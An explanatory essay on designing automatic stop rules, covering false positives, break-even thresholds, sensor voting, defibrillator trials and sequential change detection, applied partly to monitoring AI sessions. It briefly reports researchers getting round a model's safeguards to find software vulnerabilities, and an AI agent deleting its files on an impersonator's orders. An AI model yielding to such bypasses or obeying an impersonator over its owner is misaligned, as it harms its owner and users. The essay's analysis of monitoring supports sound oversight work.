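# Automatic intervention rules set in advance: triggers, false positives, human confirmation and commitment

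## What a rule for automatic intervention consists of

An automatic intervention rule sets in advance which signal will trigger which response. For example, a fuse cuts the current when it exceeds a certain strength. Some stock exchanges halt trading after a steep enough fall in prices, and a company that runs an AI system may decide in advance what kind of conduct will end a session. Such rules appeal to people when danger can develop faster than they can deliberate, or when they distrust the choice they would make under pressure. Their weakness is that signals are sometimes wrong, and if nobody has to confirm the response, a false signal triggers it as quickly as a correct one.

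The emergency stop on a factory machine is close to the simplest rule for automatic intervention. Under *Safety of machinery* (2015), a design standard from the International Organization for Standardization, a single human action must trigger the stop, and the machine does the rest automatically. The stop overrides all other functions except protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person. It holds until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard also requires a design that lets a person press the button without first considering what will follow.

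On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar all foreign nationals from two language models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was a response to a report in which Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day as the order, called the finding too narrow to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company's later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), showed that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in treating the finding as minor, and the government's reasoning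 is hard to check because, as the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, the directive remains unpublished. Access was restored on July 1, after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described as a fragile truce. As far as the public record shows, both sides accepted that the demonstration had happened but disagreed about what it proved.

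### The parts of a rule

On the factory machine, every part of the rule is easy to identify. The signal is the pressure of a hand on the button. The trigger, the condition that sets off the response, is any press. The response is to stop the machine. Anyone who can reach the button has the authority to act. The conditions for resuming are a manual reset and then a separate start.

Perez divides the problem of stopping similarly, into what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. Most of this was unsettled in the June order. Anthropic had the technical means to cut access, but the parties disputed the rest. No rule set in advance specified what kind of bypass should lead to a withdrawal, and Anthropic complained afterwards that governments "have no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The parties also had to improvise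 the conditions for resuming access. The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. By the company's own account, the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

The parts are worth keeping separate because a rule can be sound in one and useless in another. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. The escalator had a stop button with the markings the law requires, and anyone was allowed to press it. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Perez, who recounts the case, contrasts it with the opposite failure, pressing the button without cause, which can injure people on the steps. Rules can also fail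 on authority. In another of Perez's cases, an AI agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

He also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. Machine coding of press-based incident reports is imprecise, so the proportions are less reliable than the finding that different parts are missing in different settings.

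### What an alarm is worth

A trigger can raise an alarm when there is no danger, which is a false positive, or fail to raise one when there is, which is a miss. The rates of these errors are properties of the detector, and people usually quote them when they call a detector good. But someone who has just heard an alarm needs to know the probability that it is true. This probability, called the posterior, also depends on the base rate, which is how common the danger was before any alarm sounded.

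Take an invented system on which one session in 10,000 is harmful. An alarm catches 90% of the harmful sessions and also sounds for 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million sessions the expected counts are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,089 alarms, 90 are true. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table. With b for the base rate, d for the share of dangers caught and a for the false positive rate, the posterior p is

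p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)a) = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.0089.

So the posterior probability of harm is about 0.9%, and more than 99 alarms in 100 are false. An alarm is still informative, since it raises that probability about 89-fold, but the probability stays low because it started at only 0.01%.

This result surprises most people, and Axelsson (1999) admits in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that it surprised him. His example is a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of which come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false positive rate, about 58% would be true. Axelsson assumed these frequencies rather than measuring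 them, but for any rare danger, the false positive rate limits how reliable a detector's alarms can be. In the invented system, catching every harmful session instead of 90% of them raises the posterior only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting false positives tenfold raises it to 8.3%.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a well-known medical example, in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of positive results are correct.

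A detector's test results can mislead someone writing a rule in two ways. First, the base rate in the test may be very different from the base rate in use. If half the sessions in a test set are harmful, nearly 99 in 100 of the invented detector's alarms will be true, but more than 99 in 100 of its alarms on the live system will be false. Second, the false alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per check or per session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the probability that the monitor's score crosses the threshold at any step of a safe sequence. A monitor that checks repeatedly has many chances to err. If the 1% in the example applied to each check instead of each session, and the checks were independent, a harmless session with 100 checks would set off the alarm 63% of the time.

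An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that in computer security, acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Whether 0.9% is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Known noise and unknown reliability

The calculation took the 90% and the 1% as given. A company with a large archive of past sessions could estimate both by having people check a sample. An alarm of this sort is noisy, but because its error rates are known, the expected loss of each possible action can be calculated by multiplying the loss in each case by the probability of that case and adding the results. Suppose an undetected harm is a loss of 1,000 units, a wrongful stop is a loss of 50, and a rightful stop averts the whole harm at no loss.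 At a posterior of 0.89%, letting the session run has an expected loss of 8.9 units and stopping it has one of 49.6, so on these figures the session should run.

Expected utility theory needs a number for how good each outcome is and a single probability for how likely it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out. For some alarms, nobody has that probability. There was no series of reports like Amazon's from which to count how often one comes before serious misuse of a model. One can always guess, but the calculation then treats the guess exactly like a measured frequency. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) records the standing criticism that the Bayesian approach gives the weight of evidence behind a probability no role in the choice.

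There are several ways to go on, and each adds an assumption that the evidence does not supply. Suppose that in the invented system the false positive rate is unknown but lies somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. The posterior then lies between 8.3% and 0.9%, and the expected losses come out as follows:

| | If the rate is 1% | If the rate is 0.1% | Worst expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
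| Let the session run | 8.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 36.7 |
| Stop it | 49.6 | 45.9 | 49.6 | 40.6 |

A worst-case rule, also called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), compares the values in the fourth column and stops the session. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares this rule with several others. Minimax regret uses the last column, picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, and lets the session run. Regret is the amount by which the expected loss of the chosen action exceeds that of the better action at the true rate. A Bayesian who gives the two extreme rates equal probability before the alarm also lets the session run, at a posterior of about 1.6%. That figure is near the bottom of the range because an alarm is itself evidence that the detector is noisy.

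The same alarm with the same costs therefore leads to opposite responses, depending on the method chosen. A small change in the assumed range can also reverse the response. If the lower end is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, minimax regret switches to stopping, although nobody had measured that lower end. Anyone who sets a rule in advance for an alarm of unknown reliability has to pick one of these methods as part of the rule, and should state that choice.

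In the model of financial markets in Epstein and Schneider's *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing* (2008), investors who dislike ambiguity assume that news of uncertain quality has whatever quality would hurt them most, so they react more strongly to bad news than to good. By the same logic, a worst-case rule will intervene often, because it takes a dubious alarm as reliable and a dubious all-clear as worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* covers models that replace a single probability with something looser, such as a range. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* describes a known defect in the usual way of updating these models, called inertia. If the starting range is too wide, new evidence may never narrow it, so a rule that starts from total ignorance may be unable to learn from its own record.

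### Two meanings of "tripwire"

People who write about automatic intervention rules often call the trigger a tripwire, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the literal sense, a tripwire is a detector that sets something off when a foot catches the wire. Engineers extend this sense to any trigger installed or announced in advance. Such a tripwire can fail in the same ways as other detectors, through false positives and misses.

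In deterrence theory, a tripwire is a body of troops. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), a study of forward deployments, defines it as a force too small to stop or significantly slow an attack. Thomas Schelling, the American deterrence theorist, asked in 1966 what 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could do against the Red Army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would leave the United States no graceful way to stay out. Glenn Snyder had already written in 1961 that the purpose of the tripwire was to implicate the nuclear powers by something stronger than a treaty. The garrison wasn't needed to detect an attack, which Snyder said would be evident once Soviet forces crossed the border.

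With a tripwire of this kind, the troops may die and their government may still do nothing. *The Truth About Tripwires* considers this a serious possibility because leaders can talk a public out of wanting revenge, and it concludes that the deterrent value of such forces is exaggerated. When an AI developer publishes a capability level at which it will pause, readers may take the announcement as a detector setting or as a pledge that would make failing to pause damaging to the developer. Good measurements support the first interpretation but do little to show that the developer would suffer for not pausing.

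### Binding rules and guidelines

A guideline lists what a decision-maker should consider when the alarm sounds and leaves the decision open. A binding rule either removes the decision or penalizes departures from the rule. A machine's wiring can remove the decision. A statute can set penalties, and a government can make a threat so publicly that it would lose votes by backing down, which scholars of deterrence call tying one's hands.

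The precision of a rule's trigger is also separate from how binding the rule is. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use when they have "reason to consider" that the system presents a certain kind of risk. This duty is legally binding, but deciding when it applies takes judgment. The Act also requires that such systems have a stop button or something similar, but Perez finds nothing in it about who may order the button pressed or on what evidence. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) is part of a voluntary scheme that no outsider can enforce, but its trigger is more definite than the Act's. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria, including how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how easily others could find it. Anthropic proposes to start on countermeasures at once when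 a case in the most severe class is confirmed.

Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop an AI system in only seven. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again.

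## Where to set the trigger when alarms can be false

When the probability of harm is 0.9%, stopping a session in the invented system causes a greater average loss than letting it run. Someone writing a rule in advance needs to know the probability above which stopping causes the smaller loss.

### The break-even probability

Let L be the loss that a rightful intervention averts and F the cost of a wrongful one. If the probability of danger is p, intervening saves pL on average and costs (1 − p)F on average. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when

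pL > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + L).

With F at 50 and L at 1,000, the threshold is 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The alarm's 0.9% is far below that, so it doesn't justify an automatic stop at these values.

Doctors have used this formula since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), on treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. B corresponds to L, and H to F. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to F, so someone writing a rule who can't estimate either may still be able to say that one is about twenty times the other.

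L should include only the harm that the stop prevents, minus any loss the stop causes even when it is justified. Entering the whole harm is an easy mistake that makes L too large. If the alarm usually came too late to prevent more than half the harm, L would be 500 and the threshold 9.1%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a weight for people who mind the two kinds of loss differently. In their version, a patient who minds harm from treatment twice as much as equal harm from the disease needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.

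The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude from the model that a test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the threshold. The invented alarm leaves the probability below the 4.8% threshold, so it is useless as a trigger for this stop. It could still trigger a milder response. One that averted the same harm but caused a loss of only 5 units when the alarm was false would have a threshold of 0.5%.

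### How strong the evidence has to be

The same rule can be written as a demand on the detector. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the probability of the alarm if there is danger, divided by its probability if there is none. For the invented alarm it is 0.9/0.01, or 90. Multiplying the odds of danger before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. Since the odds have to reach F/L for intervention to pay, the ratio has to be at least

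((1 − b) / b) × (F / L) = 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500,

where b is the base rate. The alarm has less than a fifth of the required strength. This version of the rule is convenient because the people who build a detector can measure its likelihood ratio without knowing where anyone will use it, while the 500 depends entirely on where they use it.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff at which the alarm sounds. A lower cutoff catches more dangers but produces more false positives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangers caught against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff. It starts at the corner where the alarm never sounds and ends at the corner where it always does, getting flatter along the way. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain that the slope at any point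 equals the likelihood ratio of a case that scores exactly at that cutoff. The best cutoff is where the slope equals the odds against danger multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed danger, which is again 500 here.

This matters because the alarm's ratio of 90 is an average over everything that sets it off. Some sessions barely pass the cutoff, while others score far above it and are much stronger evidence. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the current cutoff catches 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. Moving the cutoff up to the score with a likelihood ratio of 500 has this effect over a million sessions:

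| | Rightful stops | Wrongful stops | Net gain over never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cutoff | 90 | 9,999 | −410,000 |
| Stricter cutoff | 53 | 211 | +42,000 |

The stricter rule misses nearly half the harmful sessions, and four in five of its stops are still wrongful. Yet it is the best cutoff for this detector at these costs, so a high share of wrongful stops doesn't by itself show that the trigger is badly set.

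A good cutoff in one setting can be a bad one in another. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose the cutoffs for screening donated blood. Doctors later used the same tests, with the same cutoffs, to diagnose people, although telling a healthy person that they may have HIV does much more harm than throwing away a pint of good blood. The base rate varied even more, with estimates of infection ranging from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If each kind of error did the same harm in every setting, the best slope would run from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinics.

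If nobody sets a cutoff, the people who read the detector will each set their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 of them with ultrasound and 133 with electrical eddy currents. Some technicians reported almost no false cracks, while others reported cracks in nearly every uncracked specimen. Bases also differed widely in how well their technicians could tell cracked metal from uncracked metal, so a common cutoff would have solved only part of the problem.

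### Voting among several sensors

Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases misses. Another way to strengthen the evidence is to use several detectors and require some of them to agree. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, explains that a "two-out-of-three" arrangement in a process plant has three devices, any two of which can shut the plant down. According to *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021), many plants have moved to this arrangement from one or two sensors to reduce false shutdowns.

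Suppose the invented system had several copies of its alarm and that their errors were independent. With three copies, the probability that at least two sound in a harmful session is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%. In a harmless session it is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Working out the other arrangements in the same way gives:

| Alarms needed for a stop | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions stopped | Posterior | Net gain per million sessions |
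|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | −410,000 |
| One of two | 99% | 1.99% | 0.5% | −896,000 |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% | 45% | +76,000 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 25% | +82,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting cuts misses from 10% to 2.8% and false positives by a factor of more than 30. The posterior probability of harm is now 25%, well above the 4.8% threshold, so an automatic stop is justified. Requiring two of two votes makes each stop more likely to be right, but two of three does better overall. It catches 16 more harmful sessions per million, which outweighs some 200 extra wrongful stops given the relative harm of the two errors.

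These improvements depend on sensors erring independently, which real sensors often don't. They may share a power supply or a design fault, or one technician may calibrate them all wrongly. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand include the loss of shared utilities among the causes of false shutdowns, along with false demands, where a harmless event resembles the danger. If a flash of sunlight sets off three flame detectors at once, no voting rule among them will prevent the false alarm.

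Engineers often describe this dependence with a single number, beta, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated betas of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. They counted failures to respond to a danger, so their figures don't directly measure shared false alarms. A calculation in *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* attributes most false trips of redundant sensors and logic units to common causes.

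In the invented system, suppose that 10% of each alarm's false positives come from a cause that sets off all three, and that the miss rate is unchanged. The false positive rate of the two-out-of-three rule rises from 0.03% to 0.12%, and the posterior falls from 25% to 7.3%. The stop is no longer justified once the shared portion exceeds about 17%, and at 20% the posterior is 4.2%. If the three alarms are copies of the same software reading the same input, they will always agree, and the posterior returns to 0.9%. A different kind of detector is therefore often a better use of money than another copy.

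Some plants make the dependence worse without analysing it. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* describes facilities that use the same three sensors to control a process and to trigger its emergency shutdown, even though the shutdown is meant to protect against control system failures. A sensor fault could then both create the danger and prevent the shutdown.

### What a wrongful intervention costs

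So far we have assumed that F is 50 units. In practice, someone has to estimate it, and the service lost while the system is stopped is only one of several components.

Stopping can itself cause damage. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, point out that false shutdowns on oil and gas installations stress equipment and create hazards when operators restart the process. A stop may also affect people who had nothing to do with the alarm. Swets and colleagues note that when one aircraft responds to a wind-shear warning by circling a busy airport, the extra strain on air traffic control can last for several hours.

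Reviewing alarms also takes time. If each review in the invented system took ten minutes, a million sessions would require nearly 1,700 hours of review, almost all of it spent on harmless sessions.

False alarms also make later alarms less effective, because people respond more slowly to a warning that is usually wrong. Cockpit warnings were false so often that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to switch off their collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and controllers. Assessing each false alarm separately misses this harm, which appears later when people respond worse to a real danger or staff disable the alarm.

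Estimates of F are probably too low, for several reasons. The people who choose a detector are often not the people it interrupts. Buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false positives, and manufacturers supplied what they asked for. Engineers also tend to treat a stopped machine as a safe one. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) explains that most industrial safety systems shut the process down if a component fails or the power goes out, which makes them prone to stopping when there is no danger. A missed danger usually becomes obvious, but it is hard to learn from an unnecessary stop, because nobody sees what would have happened without it and it can be mistaken for one that prevented harm.

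Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, adds that medical decision-makers often don't know, or won't reveal, what ratio of benefits to harms their threshold implies. Anyone can use the formula to calculate that ratio from the threshold. A company that stopped every session on the single alarm would be acting as if a missed harm were at least 111 times as bad as a wrongful stop, so the trigger is wrong if its managers find that ratio absurd.

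When F is small compared with L, the threshold rises almost in proportion to F. Doubling F from 50 to 100 raises it from 4.8% to 9.1%. Suppose the company had counted only the lost service and set F at 5. The threshold would appear to be 0.5%, the posterior after a single alarm would exceed it, and the company would expect to gain 40,000 units per million sessions. If F were actually 50, it would lose 410,000. The two-out-of-three rule with independent errors allows a much larger mistake, since it remains worthwhile until F reaches about 326. Someone designing a rule who is unsure of F should therefore prefer one whose posterior is far above the threshold to one whose posterior is only just above it.

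### A trial with implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator follows an automatic intervention rule. It monitors the heart, and if the rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time, it delivers rapid pacing or an electric shock without human confirmation. The device is meant to stop fast rhythms in the lower chambers of the heart, which can kill within minutes, but rhythms that start in the upper chambers can also be fast enough to trigger it.

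Doctors used to program these devices to act quickly and at fairly low heart rates because they thought this was necessary to prevent sudden death. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that they knew this caused more unneeded shocks but accepted them in exchange for speed. In the terms used here, they took L to be a life and F to be an unpleasant experience. There were signs that F was larger. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, rhythms from the heart's upper chambers accounted for over 80% of wrongful shocks, and *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that such shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death. This association doesn't prove that the shocks caused the deaths, because a failing heart may cause both.

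The MADIT-RIT trial, which appeared in 2012, tested the settings directly. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three programs:

| Program | When the device begins treatment |
|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute, after a short delay |
| High-rate | From 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199 beats, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 and above |

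Both new programs reduced wrongful treatment. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports a hazard ratio of 0.21 compared with conventional programming, meaning that at any given time wrongful treatment was about a fifth as likely. More surprisingly, the hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.45, so devices that intervened less often were associated with fewer deaths.

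The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on wrongful treatment. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* reports that only 71 of the 1,500 patients died during an average follow-up of 1.4 years, 23 of them from causes outside the heart. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the results "hypothesis generating". Other studies make it more credible that delaying or limiting treatment does patients little harm. In a second randomized trial, ADVANCE III, a longer detection time reduced wrongful shocks without increasing fainting. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rates above 220 beats a minute. About 2% a year received wrongful treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to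 the setting.

If the effect on deaths is real, the old threshold used wrong values for both F and L. F was too low, because treating a heart that doesn't need it can injure it. L also appears to have been too high, because the new programs reduced even the treatments that doctors classed as appropriate, without making patients worse off. The College's summary suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves, so interrupting one of those had counted as a rescue even though it prevented no harm. The summary also raises the possibility that the pacing did harm as well as the shocks.

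Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial that the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff wrote to accompany the trial. Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before the device acts, and admitted that this means "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". Recommendations changed accordingly. *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator* lists the settings recommended to doctors in Japan after the trial, including either a 60-second delay or monitoring alone for rhythms from 170 beats a minute.

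### Catastrophic stakes

One might object that this weighing is unnecessary when the danger is catastrophic, because F/(F + L) shrinks towards zero as the loss L grows. If the loss is large enough, any alarm would seem to justify a stop.

The objection is partly right. If F stays at 50 in the invented system, stopping on every alarm means 9,999 wrongful stops for 90 rightful ones, which loses about 5,555 units for each harm averted. If L rises above that, the company should stop on the single alarm. A loss of 5,555 is only five or six times the original figure, so serious but ordinary harms can justify acting on a poor alarm.

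The same argument extends to sessions without an alarm, of which ten in a million are harmful. Stopping all of those sessions too would cost about 4.95 million units per harm averted, so if L is higher than that, the argument requires stopping them as well. The company would then have no use for an alarm, because it shouldn't be running the system. Someone who argues that the stakes are too high to ignore any alarm therefore needs to explain why they still allow the company to run the system when there is no alarm.

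The probability of a very rare danger can also remain far below even a tiny threshold after an alarm. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in airline luggage, catching 95% of bombs and flagging 5% of harmless bags, would produce five million false positives for every bomb it found. Whether that is tolerable depends on the response to an alarm. If staff open each flagged bag at a cost of $10, each bomb found costs $50 million, which many people would consider a fair price for an airliner full of passengers. If each alarm empties the terminal at a cost of $1 million, each bomb found costs $5 trillion. In aircraft wing inspections, cracks are also so rare that even a fairly strict cutoff tends to produce an unworkable number of false reports, although weighing lives against dollars seems to call for a very low one.

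A wrongful intervention can often cause the same kind of catastrophe it was meant to avert, but the objection also treats F as fixed and modest while L grows without limit. A wrongful shock to the heart, for example, can itself set off a dangerous rhythm. Let q be the probability that a wrongful intervention causes a loss as large as the one it was meant to avert. Then F is at least qL, so the threshold can't fall below q/(1 + q), however large L becomes. If q is 1%, that minimum is 0.99%. The invented alarm gives a posterior of only 0.89%, so it would never justify a stop.

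Defenders of precaution can reply that expected values make sense for losses that people can absorb and average out over many cases. A wrongful stop is usually such a loss, since the service comes back the next day. A catastrophe may be irreversible, and later good outcomes can't make up for it. On this view, the rule should keep the risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit and accept however many wrongful stops that takes. If the limit were one missed harm per million sessions, the one-of-two arrangement would meet it, with nearly 20,000 wrongful stops.

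A limit of this kind still implies a value for preventing the harm, even if nobody states it. Compared with the single alarm, the one-of-two arrangement averts nine more harms per million sessions and adds about 9,900 wrongful stops. That is 1,100 wrongful stops, or 55,000 units, for each extra harm averted. A defender of precaution can accept that trade-off, and it may well be reasonable for an irreversible loss. The case for precaution is stronger still when nobody knows the false positive rate, because the large number of wrongful stops that counts against acting is then a guess.

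The reply works best where a stop causes little disruption and is easy to undo, as when staff open a suspicious bag. It helps much less where the intervention is also irreversible, because the demand to avoid an irreversible loss applies to acting as well as to waiting. Those cases require an estimate of q, which is likely to be at least as uncertain as the estimate of the danger.

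## Acting now or waiting for more evidence

The break-even threshold applies to a single alarm, after which somebody either intervenes or doesn't. Most monitors instead produce a stream of evidence, such as a temperature reading every second or a score for every request to an AI system. A rule for a stream has a third option, to keep watching. This strengthens the evidence but lets harm accumulate if the danger is real.

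### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the invented system has a monitor that checks requests one at a time, flagging half of those in a harmful session and a tenth of those in a harmless one. A flag is therefore five times as likely if the session is harmful, and an unflagged request is 0.56 times as likely. If the requests are independent, multiplying the ratios for each request gives the strength of all the evidence so far. Adding their logarithms is easier: each flag adds ln 5, or 1.61, to a running total, and each unflagged request subtracts 0.59.

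The statistician Abraham Wald used this total in his 1945 sequential probability ratio test. The user sets an upper and a lower boundary and updates the total after every observation. The user concludes that there is danger if the total reaches the upper boundary, and that there is none if it reaches the lower one. Otherwise, the user takes another observation. For a false positive rate α and a miss rate β, the upper boundary is roughly ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower is roughly ln(β/(1 − α)).

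Stopping a session in the invented system requires a likelihood ratio of about 500, which puts the upper boundary at 6.2. With a lower boundary of −2.3, the test misses at most about 10% of harmful sessions and stops at most 0.18% of harmless ones. It reaches a verdict after about 12 requests on average in a harmful session and 7 in a harmless one, while a test with a fixed number of requests would need 19 to stay within the same limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this kind, whether or not the danger is real (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The proof assumes independent observations that all follow the same distribution.

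### Detecting a change

Wald's test also assumes that a session is harmful from the start or not at all. But an attacker may take over an account that has been harmless for months. After 1,000 harmless requests, a simple running total would be about −370, and it would take more than 700 harmful requests to bring it up to a useful boundary.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM procedure, which resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

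new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio of the latest observation).

An attacker who takes over before the sixth request might produce this sequence:

| Request | Flag | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.59 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | yes | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | no | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 4 | no | −0.59 | 0.43 |
| 5 | no | −0.59 | 0 (reset) |
| 6 | yes | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 7 | yes | +1.61 | 3.22 |
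| 8 | no | −0.59 | 2.63 |
| 9 | yes | +1.61 | 4.24 |

The rule acts when the total reaches a boundary. The isolated false flag at the second request has no lasting effect, while the flags after the takeover add up.

An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that this gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but performs badly on small changes because it ignores earlier observations.

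### How long detection takes

A higher boundary makes false positives rarer and detection slower. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden found the best possible trade-off between the two. When false positives are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false positives) / information per observation.

Lorden averaged the delay over what happens after the change, but assumed the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable history before it. The information per observation, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that each observation adds to the total once the danger has begun, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. CUSUM approaches Lorden's limit as false positives become rarer, and Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, credit George Moustakides with later proving that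 it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

The invented monitor supplies about 0.5 nats per request. To have only one false positive per 10,000 requests, the total has to reach ln 10,000, or 9.2, which takes about 18 requests. Making false positives ten times rarer adds ln 10/0.5, or about 5 requests. Weaker evidence costs far more time:

| Information per observation | One false positive per 1,000 | Per 10,000 | Per 100,000 |
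|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| 0.05 nats | 138 | 184 | 230 |
| 0.005 nats | 1,382 | 1,842 | 2,303 |

The last row is for a bell curve whose mean shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, a change too small to see in the readings. Xie and colleagues simulated this shift at observation 500, and CUSUM detected it 60 observations later. With a boundary half as high, CUSUM would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the same shift with a different procedure, which took about 500 observations to detect it. Detection times vary widely between single runs, so a rule that looks fast in a demonstration may be slow on average.

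The formula also helps in choosing the boundary. Suppose a takeover begins once in 500,000 requests and does its 1,000 units of harm evenly over 50 requests, at 20 units each. With one false positive per 10,000 requests, there are 50 wrongful stops for every takeover, and together they cause a loss of 2,500 units, more than the takeover itself. Making false positives 1% rarer delays detection by 0.02 requests, which adds 0.4 units of harm per takeover, so it is worthwhile as long as wrongful stops cause a loss of more than 40 units per takeover. The loss falls to 40 units at about one false positive per 625,000 requests, with a detection delay of 27 requests. This setting still lets more than half the harm through, but the total loss is 574 units per takeover, compared with 1,000 for never stopping.

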